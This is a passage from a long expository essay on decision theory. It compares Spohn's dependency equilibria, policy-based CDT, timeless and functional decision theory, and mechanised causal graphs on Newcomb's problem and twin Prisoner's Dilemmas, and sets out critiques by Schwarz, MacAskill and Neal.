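Spohn also shows how to get from the reflexive graph back to an ordinary decision graph without losing the link between act and prediction. To do this, he needs rules for deleting a node. If the deleted node is C, the smaller graph keeps every arrow that didn't involve C and gains an arrow from A to B in any of these cases:

- A → C → B
- A ← C → B, where A comes before B
- A → D ← C → B, where A and D come before B

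In the last case, someone who knows both A and D can infer something about C, and therefore about B.

An arrow in the smaller graph can therefore stand for a common cause instead of a direct influence. For example, deleting air pressure from the barometer graph leaves an arrow from the reading to the storm, because the reading falls first. The arrow correctly shows that the two are related, but someone who read it as an influence would wrongly expect turning the needle to cause a storm.

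Under the same rules, the agent still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The prediction comes before the act, so deleting the decision node leaves an arrow from the prediction to the act, and the agent removes this arrow when she intervenes on her act.

Spohn therefore changes the common-cause rule for decision nodes so that the new arrow always runs from the act to the decision's other effects, even if those effects came first. The smaller graph then has an arrow from the act to the prediction. Intervening on the act leaves that arrow in place, so the agent takes one box.

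The arrow from the act to the prediction runs backwards in time, but Spohn doesn't believe in backwards causation. He calls it a "shadow arrow", which results from omitting a common cause from the smaller graph. He justifies it by arguing that timing shouldn't matter. Suppose the prediction came just after the act but still resulted from the same earlier decision. The ordinary rule would then give an arrow from the act to the prediction, and that arrow would remain after the intervention. Since the causal structure is the same in both cases, he thinks the arrow should remain in both.

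One could also treat the two cases alike by removing the link in both, as ordinary CDT does. Spohn's rule makes sense if the agent sets the decision node, because the backward arrow then gives her the right expected payoffs. If she can set only her act, the backward arrow misleads her just as the arrow from the barometer to the storm does.

### Dependency equilibria

Spohn (2003), in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations*, had earlier applied the idea to games. He starts with a joint probability distribution p, which gives the probability of each pair of acts, such as Alice cooperating while Sue defects. The distribution is a *dependency equilibrium* if each player does only what has the highest expected utility conditional on her doing it. For Alice, this means that

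Σ p(b | a) × u(a, b) ≥ Σ p(b | a′) × u(a′, b)

for every act a that has positive probability and every alternative a′. The sums run over Sue's possible acts, b, and u is Alice's utility. The same condition must hold for Sue with the roles reversed.

In a *Nash equilibrium*, the standard concept in game theory, each player's choice is best for her when she holds the other's strategy fixed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, only mutual defection qualifies. Robert Aumann's *correlated equilibria* allow the players to pick a pair of acts at random, with each learning only her own part. But each player still assumes that departing from her part would not change what the other does, so she defects. In a dependency equilibrium, Alice's probabilities for Sue's choice can vary with her own act.

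To test mutual cooperation, we give it a probability of 1. Alice then defects with probability 0, so calculating p(b | Alice defects) requires dividing by zero. Spohn avoids this by using a sequence of distributions that each give every pair of acts a positive probability, with the probability of mutual cooperation approaching 1. The condition has to hold in the limit.

For example, suppose both players defect with probability ε, each of the two mismatched pairs has probability ε², and otherwise both cooperate. With the payoffs for Alice and Sue, the results are:

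| ε | Both cooperate | Both defect | Each mismatched pair | Cooperating is worth | Defecting is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 88% | 10% | 1% | $988,764 | $91,909 |
| 0.01 | 98.98% | 1% | 0.01% | $999,899 | $10,901 |
| 0.001 | 99.8998% | 0.1% | 0.0001% | $999,999 | $1,999 |

As ε shrinks, the value of cooperating approaches $1,000,000 and the value of defecting approaches $1,000. Mutual cooperation is therefore a dependency equilibrium.

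The definition requires only that some sequence give this result, and not all sequences do. Suppose Alice and Sue choose independently, each cooperating with probability 1 − ε. As ε approaches 0, these distributions also approach certain cooperation, but the value of defecting approaches $1,001,000. Alice has a reason to cooperate only if she already believes that her defecting would make Sue's defecting likely.

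Mutual defection is also a dependency equilibrium, as is every Nash equilibrium. In some dependency equilibria, both acts have positive probability. The two acts must then be equally good, so in Alice and Sue's game the dependence strength must be exactly 0.001.

Spohn's own example has smaller payoffs. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator 0. Here the dependence strength in a mixed equilibrium must be 0.5. If both players cooperate with the same probability x, each expects 1 + x. Both do best when x is 1, when they are certain to cooperate, and no other dependency equilibrium gives either player more. Spohn therefore thinks that fully rational players will cooperate.

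### What the players must believe about each other

Spohn explains the correlation between the acts by linking the players' decision nodes:

Alice's act ← Alice's decision ⇄ Sue's decision → Sue's act

Spohn avoids a causal loop by treating each decision situation as extended over time, so influence can pass back and forth. Neither act influences the other.

Alice must therefore believe that her decision situation and Sue's have influenced each other, and that cooperation is the result. She must also expect Sue to be rational in Spohn's sense and not to reconsider. Spohn accepts that doubts about the other player, or the temptation to reconsider, may make cooperation unlikely in a one-shot game.

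The source of the mutual influence is unclear. Two isolated strangers have never observed each other, whereas Newcomb's predictor may have observed the agent for years. Even Alice and Sue, who work for the same employer, learned only that morning that they could send themselves $1,000. Spohn replies that the link arises from the players' belief in each other's rationality and needs no communication or binding agreement. He suggests that people could be entangled, as photons can.

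But sharing a belief isn't the same as influencing each other. If Alice and Sue reason alike because of their similar backgrounds, the graph should look like this:

Alice's act ← Alice's decision ← class rate → Sue's decision → Sue's act

When Alice intervenes on her decision, she removes the arrow into it from the class rate, and the dependence strength is zero again. The earlier node gives her a causal reason to cooperate only if her decision has some effect on Sue. It gives no such reason to a voter who resembles a million strangers, because her policy doesn't influence theirs.

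Spohn himself raises a further objection, which he calls "the hardest question of all". Even if the players' decisions are linked, Alice could break the link and defect while Sue cooperates. In the toxin puzzle, an agent who isn't fully committed loses the reward, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma only Sue seems to suffer if Alice breaks her commitment. Spohn suggests that there could be joint commitments that are irrational for either player to break, but he doesn't develop the idea. He settles for the weaker claim that the players *may* regard their decisions as linked, which would make cooperation one rational option.

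He thinks this is enough to change what happens in repeated games. If players know which round is the last, the standard argument is that they should defect in that round, then in the round before it, and so on back to the first. This argument fails at its first step if cooperation is rational in a single round. Similar reasoning applies to a Newcomb problem that an agent faces every day for a hundred days. If the predictor is always right, a two-boxer gets $100,000 in total and a one-boxer gets $100 million.

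### Policy-based causal decision theory

A closely related theory comes from an Oxford philosophy thesis. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, proposes *policy-based causal decision theory*, in which a policy is a rule that assigns an act to each decision problem. The expected utility of an act a is

EU(a) = Σ Cr(o | do(policy = a)) × U(o)

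The sum is over the possible outcomes, o. Cr is the agent's degree of belief, U(o) is the utility of the outcome, and do(policy = a) is an intervention that gives her a policy of doing a in the present problem. In Newcomb's problem, she chooses to be, and to have been, the kind of agent who takes one box. In the smoking lesion problem, the policy doesn't affect who has the lesion, so she smokes.

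Barnett uses a gym membership example to show that this doesn't make everything in the past a matter of choice. A year's membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to the agent. She gets a $100 discount if she preregistered last year, but she can't remember whether she did. Preregistering and then joining would have been the best plan, since it would have left her $50 better off. But if she is only 30% confident that she preregistered, joining now is worth 0.3 × $50 − 0.7 × $50 = −$20, so she shouldn't join.

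Barnett's theory gives this answer because the agent's policy covers only whether she joins. One might ask why she can't choose to have preregistered if she can choose to have been a one-boxer. Barnett replies that if she is unsure whether she preregistered, she is in effect treating preregistration as independent of her policy, whereas the prediction is an effect of her policy.

Barnett suspects this theory is equivalent to Spohn's but considers it easier to use. The value of the policy node is "take one box" or "take both boxes", whereas the value of Spohn's decision node is a complete decision situation.

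### Agents that choose their "innards"

Anna Salamon's LessWrong post *Decision theory* describes agents that intervene on their own "innards", the physical circuitry connecting what they sense to what they do. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor scans the agent's brain. The agent reasons that one-boxing innards would cause the predictor to put the million in the box, so she "chooses" such innards and takes one box.

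In the Prisoner's Dilemma, these agents cooperate only if having cooperative innards would physically cause the other player to cooperate. This is because they treat their innards as uncorrelated with anything that isn't a physical effect of them, including the other player's innards. Salamon contrasts them with agents that intervene on the output of an abstract computation and that can cooperate without any physical link.

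| Proposal | What the agent sets | When it is fixed | Who else it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spohn | Her decision situation | Before the prediction, perhaps as soon as she became rational | A predictor who has observed her, or a player whose decision is linked to hers |
| Barnett | Her policy | Before the prediction | Predictors and simulations that respond to her policy |
| Salamon | Her physical circuitry | Before the brain scan | Anyone whom the circuitry physically influences |

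Barnett's treatment of psychological twins is less clear-cut. On his reading, the twin uses whatever decision procedure the agent uses. This gives her a *causal* reason to cooperate only if her policy influences his, even though it makes cooperation look attractive. If their parents or teachers gave them the same policy, intervening on hers leaves his unchanged.

### When does the agent decide?

All three proposals place the agent's choice before the prediction, but in the usual story she first hears about the boxes after the predictor has filled them. In Neal's version, participants then have ample time to think. At that point the agent can still change her mind, but she can't change what the predictor has already observed, so it is unclear whether she controls the earlier node.

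Spohn replies that people can make up their minds without noticing. Someone who has never wondered whether there are polar bears in Africa will still say at once that there aren't. Similarly, a rational agent may have been committed to one-boxing all along and discover this only when she faces the boxes. The predictor could have inferred her commitment from how rational she was in other matters. Spohn admits that this sounds strange and may be the weak part of his account.

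He also accepts that she *can* reconsider, but says she shouldn't. If she expects to decide again later, she hasn't really decided now. He thinks sticking to one box takes very little willpower, whereas drinking the toxin takes some courage and resisting the Sirens, as Ulysses knew, would take superhuman strength.

The trouble with this reply is that discovering a commitment is different from choosing one. Whichever commitment the agent discovers, she still gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes. Spohn could say that anyone who takes both was never committed to taking only one. But then her choice is only evidence about her earlier commitment, which she still can't control.

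Barnett argues that anyone who can choose an act can also choose a policy, because a policy is just a collection of problems paired with acts. On this view, an agent who takes one box today makes it true that her policy for this problem is one-boxing. But the predictor must have responded to something that already existed, such as her character or the state of her brain. If that is what "policy" means, she doesn't set it by acting today, and the predictor couldn't have observed her policy yesterday if it includes today's act.

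The objection has much less force in the toxin puzzle, because the agent hears the offer before the scan. It also doesn't apply to someone who learns about Newcomb's problem before the predictor studies her. Barnett notes that a follower of ordinary CDT with that warning would turn herself into a one-boxer if she could. The theories then differ on what she should do if she has only made a plan and could still abandon it after the boxes are filled.

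Barnett's agent carries out the plan, and would do the same in less artificial cases. In Derek Parfit's example, an armed robber breaks into a man's house and threatens his children. The robber is likely to kill the whole family so that nobody can give the police his car's number. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so threats no longer work on him and the robber has less reason to fear that he will record the number. Once the robber has driven off, a clear-thinking follower of ordinary CDT would write the number down. Barnett's agent wouldn't, even if he had somehow survived without taking the drug, because letting the robber escape was part of the best plan for saving his family.

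## Treating similar agents as running one computation

A policy belongs to one agent, so Alice's choice of policy affects Sue only if something transmits its influence to her. Some writers avoid this requirement by having Alice set something that she and Sue share. If both women decide by following the same procedure on the same facts, the procedure has one result, which each woman will reach unless she makes a mistake. A *shared-computation node* represents that result. Arrows run from it to the choice of every agent who follows the procedure, and each agent treats herself as setting the node.

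### Timeless decision theory

*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) used nodes of this kind to represent uncertainty about calculations. For example, the node that Altair adds for the two calculators' multiplication lets someone who has inspected both machines, but hasn't worked out the product, expect the same number on both displays.

Yudkowsky draws arrows from the product to the displays because uncertainty about a calculation follows the same rules of inference and screening off as uncertainty about an ordinary common cause. The arrows don't mean that a number acts on the circuits, and he makes no claim about whether computations exist in their own right.

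He then has the agent represent her own decision as the output of a computation. For Alice and a psychological twin, the graph is

Alice's choice ← output of their decision procedure → twin's choice

with arrows from both choices to Alice's payoff. *Timeless decision theory* (TDT) ranks the possible outputs by how well things would go, on average, if the procedure produced them. Yudkowsky gives the rule in words and postpones a formal version. In the notation of the earlier formulas, it is

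T(a) = Σ P(o | output = a) × u(o)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes, o. If the output is "cooperate", both twins cooperate and Alice gets $1,000,000. If it is "defect", both defect and she gets $1,000. The procedure therefore outputs "cooperate", in both rooms.

EDT gives the same figures for exact twins, but Yudkowsky wants a theory that doesn't follow EDT in medical cases. His example replaces smoking with chewing gum. A gene makes people prone to fatal throat abscesses, and gum gives some protection:

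| | Chews gum | Doesn't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Has the gene | 89% die | 99% die |
| Doesn't have the gene | 8% die | 11% die |

Suppose everyone with the gene follows a decision procedure that leads them to chew, and everyone else follows one that leads them to abstain. Then 89% of chewers die, compared with 11% of abstainers. An EDT agent who took these figures as her own chances would avoid gum. In Yudkowsky's graph, the gene affects which procedure a person follows, but neither procedure's output affects who has the gene. Someone following the first procedure asks what would happen if that procedure led all its followers to abstain. They would still have the gene, and 99% of them would die instead of 89%, so she chews.

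### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares later developed *functional decision theory* (FDT), in which an agent treats her choice as the output of a fixed mathematical function. The function takes her beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act. She asks which output would have the best results.

"Functional Decision Theory" uses the term *subjunctive dependence* for the link between two physical systems that compute the same function: the behaviour of both depends subjunctively on that function. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case. If a scribe in Paris copies down what a calculator displays, her writing depends on the calculation both causally and subjunctively. A coincidental similarity between two systems is not subjunctive dependence. If the Paris calculator and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, replacing the Paris one with a green one wouldn't change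 the colour of the one in Tokyo.

The graph for the twins has the same shape as Yudkowsky's. Under FDT, the value of an act a is

E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

E is the expected value and V is the utility of the outcome. P is the agent's probability distribution, G is her graph, and x is what she has observed. FDT(P, G, x) is the node for the function's output given those inputs, and "do" marks an intervention. Setting the node to "cooperate" gives Alice $1,000,000, and setting it to "defect" gives her $1,000.

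A follower of CDT could accept this graph, including the function node, and still defect. She would intervene on her own choice, which removes the arrow from the function to that choice, so defecting would again be worth $1,000 more. A follower of FDT would agree with her about how the choices are related but would intervene on the function node instead.

FDT also uses observations in an unusual way. In Parfit's hitchhiker problem, a driver finds an agent dying in the desert. She will take the agent to the city only if the agent is going to pay her $1,000 on arrival. She can't enforce the deal, but she can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Being left behind is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. Once in the city, a follower of CDT or EDT keeps the money, because the ride is over. The driver can usually tell this in advance, so she leaves them in the desert.

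A follower of FDT who reaches the city doesn't ask what paying would achieve now that she is safe. She asks how things would go if her function's output for this situation were "pay", including in the driver's assessment of her. If the driver is equally accurate about payers and non-payers, the values are:

- paying: 0.99 × −$1,000 + 0.01 × −$1,000,000 = −$10,990
- refusing: 0.01 × $0 + 0.99 × −$1,000,000 = −$990,000

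She pays.

### Supposing that a calculation has a different result

If the twins' function outputs "cooperate", it does so by logical necessity. To evaluate defecting, Alice then has to suppose that the function outputs "defect", which is as impossible as 6,288 + 1,048 equalling anything other than 7,336. Philosophers call this kind of supposition a *counterpossible*.

A follower of timeless decision theory (TDT) considers impossible worlds, since only one output of her computation is possible. Yudkowsky argues that causal decision theory (CDT) has a worse version of this problem. A follower of CDT considers a world in which she cooperates and her twin defects, although she knows that they are running the same computation and can see that this world contains a contradiction. A follower of TDT doesn't know which worlds are impossible until she has decided.

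Causal decision theorists can answer that they are imagining an outside force pressing one agent's button, and Yudkowsky states a form of this answer himself. This is consistent, because an agent whose button someone else presses is no longer acting on the result of her computation. The argument from consistency therefore works only against someone who already agrees that deciding is unlike having one's button pressed.

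Followers of FDT also face the more practical difficulty of deciding how far a change in the output should spread. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) treats all implementations of a function as having the same output, even in counterfactuals. This covers exact copies, but doesn't settle what happens to a procedure that is only slightly different.

Yudkowsky and Soares considered an operator that would take any logical statement and return the agent's probabilities supposing it were true. They couldn't define one, so they require the agent to start with a graph that already includes the logical dependencies. They write that working out such a graph from observation and experiment is perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. They are somewhat encouraged that mathematicians reason easily about unproved conjectures and that people can notice when others are predicting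 them. But neither skill lets Alice work out what a slightly different procedure would output if hers gave a different answer.

### When the other player may not be a copy

Alice usually won't know whether Sue runs the same computation. Suppose she does so with probability s, and otherwise cooperates at a fixed rate, r, whatever Alice's procedure outputs. Yudkowsky represents uncertainty of this kind with a "gating variable", which selects the procedure that a person follows. The gene played this role in the gum example. Here the graph is

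Alice's choice ← output of Alice's procedure → Sue's choice ← which procedure Sue follows

When Alice sets the output, she doesn't affect which procedure Sue follows, so s is the same for both options. They are worth:

- cooperating: [s + (1 − s) × r] × $1,000,000
- defecting: (1 − s) × r × $1,000,000 + $1,000

The terms containing r are identical, so they cancel. Cooperating is better when s × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000, that is, when s is above 0.001.

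| Chance that Sue runs the same computation | Rate otherwise | Cooperating is worth | Defecting is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.01 | 30% | $307,000 | $298,000 |
| 0.0005 | 30% | $300,350 | $300,850 |

In this model s is the dependence strength, so the threshold is the same as under EDT. The two theories can still disagree if r isn't fixed. For example, Alice and Sue might share a background that affects their choices even when they follow different procedures. A follower of EDT would add this correlation to s, but a follower of FDT would leave it out, just as she ignores the correlation between gum and the gene.

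The rate r cancels only because defecting pays an extra $1,000 whatever Sue does. In Hofstadter's game, defecting gains $2 against a cooperator but only $1 against a defector, so r still matters. Cooperating is better when s, the chance of facing a copy, is above (1 + r) ÷ (3 + r). This threshold is 1/3 if the players who aren't copies always defect, about 0.39 if 30% of them cooperate, and 1/2 if they all do. A one-in-a-thousand chance of facing a copy is therefore far too low to make cooperating better.

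In another case, Sue is certain to follow Alice's procedure but sometimes makes a slip that reverses her choice. If she slips with probability e, the dependence strength is 1 − 2e, and Alice should cooperate as long as e is below 49.95%, which means that Sue's choice matches hers with a probability above Lewis's threshold of 50.05%.

We shouldn't estimate s from how much two procedures have in common. Suppose Sue's procedure has the same hundred steps as Alice's, followed by one that reverses the answer. The procedures are about 99% alike, but Sue defects whenever Alice's procedure outputs "cooperate". Alice would get nothing by cooperating and $1,001,000 by defecting.

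When a predictor's model of the agent is good but imperfect, Yudkowsky suggests drawing a probabilistic arrow from the agent's computation to the prediction. He chooses this direction because the predictor would revise her model if the agent's computation were different, whereas changing the model wouldn't change the agent. He admits that this approach is "somewhat ad-hoc" and suspects that causal graphs aren't well suited to uncertainty about related mathematical facts.

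The suggestion is harder to apply to Alice and Sue, because Sue has no model of Alice to revise and there is no basis for deciding whether the arrow should run from Alice to Sue or from Sue to Alice.

### Mechanised causal graphs

In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, Matt MacDermott, Tom Everitt and Francesco Belardinelli compare decision theories by which node in a causal graph the agent picks and what she does to it. The graphs have two levels, and the lower one contains ordinary variables, such as Alice's choice, her twin's choice and her payoff. Each of these variables has one *mechanism node* above it, whose value fixes how the variable depends on its lower-level causes. The mechanism for an agent's choice is her decision rule, which is the same as her policy when she has only one choice.

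Arrows between mechanisms represent connections between ways of behaving. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from the agent's decision rule to the mechanism for the prediction, because the predictor's forecast depends on how the agent decides. All three theories can use this graph:

- EDT conditions on the act: E[U | act = a, observations]
- CDT intervenes on the act: E[U | do(act = a), observations]
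- FDT intervenes on the decision rule: E[U | do(rule = "choose a")]

U is the agent's utility. Her rule works like the earlier policy node, so setting the rule changes the prediction, but setting her act doesn't. If she conditions on her act instead, the act gives her evidence about her rule and therefore about the prediction.

The exact twins need more care. They have the same source code, and the code determines each twin's decision rule. If Alice imagines altering her rule physically, as one might edit a single copy of a program, the twin's rule stays as it was. The top level of the graph is then

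Alice's rule ← source code → twin's rule

She could instead imagine the code producing a different rule wherever anyone runs it. In that case, an arrow goes directly from her rule to her twin's:

Alice's rule → twin's rule

This is called a *logical-causal* graph. Suppose Alice thinks the code is equally likely to lead to cooperation or defection. The table gives the value of cooperating, then the value of defecting.

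| What Alice does to the graph | Physical graph | Logical-causal graph |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on her act (EDT) | $1,000,000; $1,000 | $1,000,000; $1,000 |
| Intervenes on her act (CDT) | $500,000; $501,000 | $500,000; $501,000 |
| Intervenes on her rule | $500,000; $501,000 | $1,000,000; $1,000 |

Choosing a rule instead of an act is therefore not enough to make Alice cooperate. She must also add the arrow between the rules to her model, and her twin would draw that arrow in the opposite direction. MacDermott and colleagues accept this asymmetry because they model the world from one agent's point of view, whereas a shared-computation node treats the twins symmetrically.

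The formula for FDT also leaves out the agent's observations, a feature that the authors call *updatelessness*. This matters in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where the agent can see into both boxes. The predictor has put the million in the second box only if she forecast that the agent would take just that box on seeing it full. Combining the three theories with the choice of whether to use observations gives six:

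| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent version, both boxes full | Exact twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| FDT with observations | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Updateless CDT resembles Barnett's theory. The agent's policy physically influences the predictor but not her twin, so she takes one box in Newcomb's problem and defects in the twins' game. Updatelessness makes no difference in that game because nobody observes anything before choosing.

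MacDermott and colleagues also ask how an agent could learn the probabilities she needs. For CDT, she could find people sufficiently like herself in the same situation, assign acts to them at random and record the results. For updateless CDT, she could assign decision rules at random. This method fails for FDT, because reassigning one person's rule shows only its physical effects, and nobody can make a piece of code produce a different rule everywhere it runs. They conclude that FDT has an "epistemic problem", since no one can yet explain, even in principle, how its followers would find out what they need to know.

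### Which agents run the same procedure?

Anyone who draws arrows from a shared-computation node must decide which agents they point to. This is a new form of the reference class problem, in which the class consists of all agents that run the same computation.

Counting everyone who makes the same choice as Alice would include too many people. Suppose Mary, another embezzler, cooperates because she has misread the screen. If Alice cooperates too, their choices match, but Mary would have cooperated whatever Alice's procedure produced. To exclude Mary, Alice has to know what Mary would have done if the procedure's output had been different, and Alice was relying on the graph to work that out.

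Requiring identical brains would exclude nearly everybody. Sue and Alice have different memories, so s would be zero. Similarly, the woman in the roofing example became the only member of her class once we had added enough facts about her. A useful standard has to ignore some differences, and we have to decide which ones.

Yudkowsky distinguishes an algorithm from a computation. Multiplication is an algorithm, and its result depends on the numbers. Multiplying 678 by 987 is a computation, because all its inputs are filled in and it has only one result. Strictly speaking, two people never have exactly the same inputs. For example, one may be in a room with green walls and the other in a room with blue ones. He argues that wall colour won't affect someone who decides for good reasons, so we can leave it out of the inputs. Similarly, two people who each ask whether they should chew gum are asking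 about different individuals, but both are working out whether "I" should chew gum.

He would also merge two computations if they provably give the same result, even if one is much shorter. For example, when a teacher told the young Carl Friedrich Gauss to add up the numbers from 1 to 100, Gauss saw at once that the answer was 5,050, the same result he would have got by adding them one at a time.

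Proof is a clear standard, but people's reasoning is rarely precise enough for anyone to prove such things about it. Without a proof, Alice can leave out an input only if she already knows that it doesn't affect the answer. In the earlier series of players who each saw all the previous choices, the first and the thousandth followed the same rule, but one cooperated and the other defected. The fiftieth and sixtieth both cooperated, so the ten extra choices that the sixtieth saw made no difference. FDT's notation gives these two players separate nodes because they observed different things, so the graph needs a further link between the nodes if either player is to treat her choice as settling the other's.

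Alice also has to choose how much detail to use in describing her procedure. As a made-up example, suppose she learns how 10,000 other embezzlers reason, and Sue is equally likely to be any of them.

| Description of Alice's procedure | Others who fit it | s | Gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works out the value of each output in the way Alice does | 3 | 0.0003 | −$700 |
| Asks what would happen if everyone reasoning this way chose alike | 50 | 0.005 | $4,000 |
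| Compares the payoffs and takes the better option | 6,000 | 0.6 | $599,000 |

The last row must be wrong because its description doesn't determine an output. People who compare the payoffs reach both conclusions. A shared procedure has to be specific enough to have one result, but a reference class doesn't. Roofers can form a reference class even though they die at different ages. The requirement rules out some very broad descriptions, including Hofstadter's "everyone who reasons correctly", unless correct reasoning has a single answer in this game. But it doesn't obviously rule out either of the other rows, which lead to opposite choices.

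In *Notes on "Can you control the past"*, Nate Soares says that a person's way of deciding a simple problem can exist in several places, but not the whole person with all her memories. He imagines one person using a calculator to check whether 7 divides 1,331, and another later using a different calculator to check whether 1,331 is prime. The second task may include the first as a step. Alice and Sue might likewise share only part of their reasoning, and Alice would then need to know whether that part determines what they do.

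The philosopher William MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about which procedure a physical system runs. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he imagines a foreign calculator that works like ours, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The same machine works out the negative of each answer if people there read the minus sign as we do, but gives the same answers as ours if they use the sign in the opposite way. MacAskill infers that whether two systems run the same algorithm depends on how we interpret their outputs. If he is right, FDT's advice depends on that interpretation too.

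Defenders of FDT reply that the interpretation doesn't matter. If our calculator gave a different answer, the foreign one would display the negative of that answer, so anyone who knows one display can work out the other. Alice likewise needs only to know how her output translates into Sue's.

This deals with the calculators, but defenders also need to limit which translations count. With a complicated enough translation, almost any two processes could be said to match. And if the only test is whether someone can work out one output from the other, ordinary correlations will pass too, including the ones FDT is meant to ignore.

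### Exact twins and approximate ones

Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can you control the past?* uses a case that avoids these difficulties. The authorities copy an agent that is a deterministic computer program and put the two copies in identical simulated rooms, each with a whiteboard. Whatever one copy draws on its whiteboard, the other draws too. Each can either send the other a million dollars or take a thousand for itself. Carlsmith thinks taking the thousand would be a clear mistake, even though neither copy has any causal influence on the other.

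The example is a serious challenge to CDT. Lewis would still have taken the thousand, but it is hard to treat another agent's choice as a fixed background fact while watching its pen follow one's own. Soares describes the case more cautiously than Carlsmith's title suggests. He writes in his notes that the decision procedure controls the future of each of its instances, and he doesn't think that he personally controls what happens elsewhere.

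The argument relies on the fact that the copies must choose alike, so only two of the four outcomes are possible. But Alice and Sue can choose differently without either making a mistake, so all four outcomes are possible for them, and Alice can't rule out the one in which she gets nothing.

Extending Carlsmith's conclusion to similar agents requires explaining what happens as the copies become less alike. If a single altered neuron broke the connection, the theory would apply to no two human beings. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that imperfections in a predictor's model weaken the dependence without eliminating it. The partial-copy formula seems to fit this, since the gain from cooperating falls steadily, by $1,000 for each 0.001 decrease in s.

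But the formula is smooth only because it averages over two possibilities, that Sue is a copy and that she isn't. It covers Alice's uncertainty about which procedure Sue runs, but not a case where Alice knows her partner runs a slightly different procedure. Under a strict reading, s is then zero, however similar the two procedures are. Under a looser reading, s is positive, but nobody has given a rule for calculating it.

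The degree to which two agents share a computation is hard to measure by testing, even when both are programs. A researcher could slightly alter one copy of a program, run both versions through thousands of games and count how often they agree. If they agree 98% of the time, they might share a computation, or each might independently cooperate in 99% of games. Editing one version wouldn't show which explanation is right, because the other would behave as before in either case.

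### Helping other instances at one's own expense

Critics also object to FDT even when everyone agrees about who runs the procedure. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz imagines a man deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to think his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. The man would rather live miserably than never have existed. If FDT's output were "don't have children", he would probably never have been born, so FDT recommends having them. A follower of CDT with the same father stays childless and has a better life.

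Like cooperating with a possible copy, the recommendation has the agent accept a sure loss because of a much larger benefit that depends on s. According to *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, Schwarz, who refereed the paper on FDT, has called advice of this kind "insane".

*A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's "On Functional Decision Theory"* replies that the example is unfair because it stipulates that the father followed FDT. If each son's father had followed the same theory as the son, most followers of CDT in this situation would never have been born. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that someone could design a problem that enriches only people who always pick the first option in alphabetical order, but this wouldn't show that those people choose well. Yudkowsky and Soares do consider it fair to reward people for what they do, or for what a predictor expects them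 to do. The reply to Schwarz shows that families of FDT followers would be more likely to survive, but not that a man who already exists has anything to lose by staying childless, which is what Schwarz was questioning.

In MacAskill's best-known example, which is more extreme, an agent must either take the left-hand box for free or pay $100 to take the right-hand one. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases has simulated her and put a bomb in the left-hand box if the simulation went right. The agent can see the bomb, and she knows from a note that the predictor expected her to go right. FDT still recommends going left, because if that were her procedure's output, there would almost certainly be no bomb and she would save $100. MacAskill takes this as strong evidence against FDT, since she can see that going left will kill her.

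Defenders answer that hardly anyone who follows the procedure ever sees a bomb, and that an agent who does see one may be the simulation. Critics respond that she could know she isn't, for example if we stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious.

FDT gives its advice in these two cases because it ignores observations. The version of FDT that uses observations still recommends that Alice cooperate with an exact copy, but it would allow the man to stay childless, given that he exists, and would recommend that the agent pay the $100, given that she sees a bomb. MacDermott and colleagues suggest getting this version by reversing the arrow between the rule and the act, so that choosing an act logically affects the rule behind it.

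The other main complaint is that FDT is too underspecified to give any real recommendations. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* argues this, and also that the recommendations people attribute to FDT are implausible. Using observations may remove some of the implausible advice, but it doesn't help with the underspecification, because Alice would still need to know which other agents' rules depend on hers.

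## Newcomb's problem with predictors that classify and predictors that simulate

Most accounts of Newcomb's problem leave out how the predictor works, which determines whether the forecast depends on the agent's own decision procedure. Neal describes two kinds of predictor in detail. One sorts people into categories and predicts that each person will do what their category usually does, which a rich and unscrupulous person could do today. The other simulates the participant's thoughts in detail, which may never be possible. Neal defends CDT and argues that it recommends taking both boxes if the predictor classifies, but only one if it simulates.

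### A predictor that sorts people into categories

The classifier relies on the fact that most habits differ between groups. Philosophy students probably differ from other people in how much they like popcorn and how well they play backgammon, and it would be a coincidence if they took one box at exactly the same rate as everyone else.

Broad groups contain many one-boxers and two-boxers, so the predictor does better by combining attributes. One of Neal's categories contains people who were born in North America, have never taken a philosophy course, are under 180 cm tall and have a brain volume above 1,300 cubic centimetres. Those four attributes and their opposites give 16 categories. An attribute can improve predictions without influencing anyone's choice. Height, for example, may help only because it correlates with sex.

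Each category i has a share of the population, w_i, and a class rate, q_i, the proportion of its members who would take one box. The predictor fills the opaque box for its members with probability p_i. Her accuracy is then:

- for one-boxers: Σ p_i q_i w_i ÷ Σ q_i w_i
- for two-boxers: Σ (1 − p_i)(1 − q_i) w_i ÷ Σ (1 − q_i) w_i

In the first line, the numerator is the share of the population who take one box and find it full, and the denominator is the share who take one box. Neal requires the two accuracies to be equal, so the predictor must choose the p_i values to make them equal.

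In his example, 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a category in which 55% do. Among 1,000 people, that gives:

| | Take one box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Larger category | 40 | 760 |
| Smaller category | 110 | 90 |

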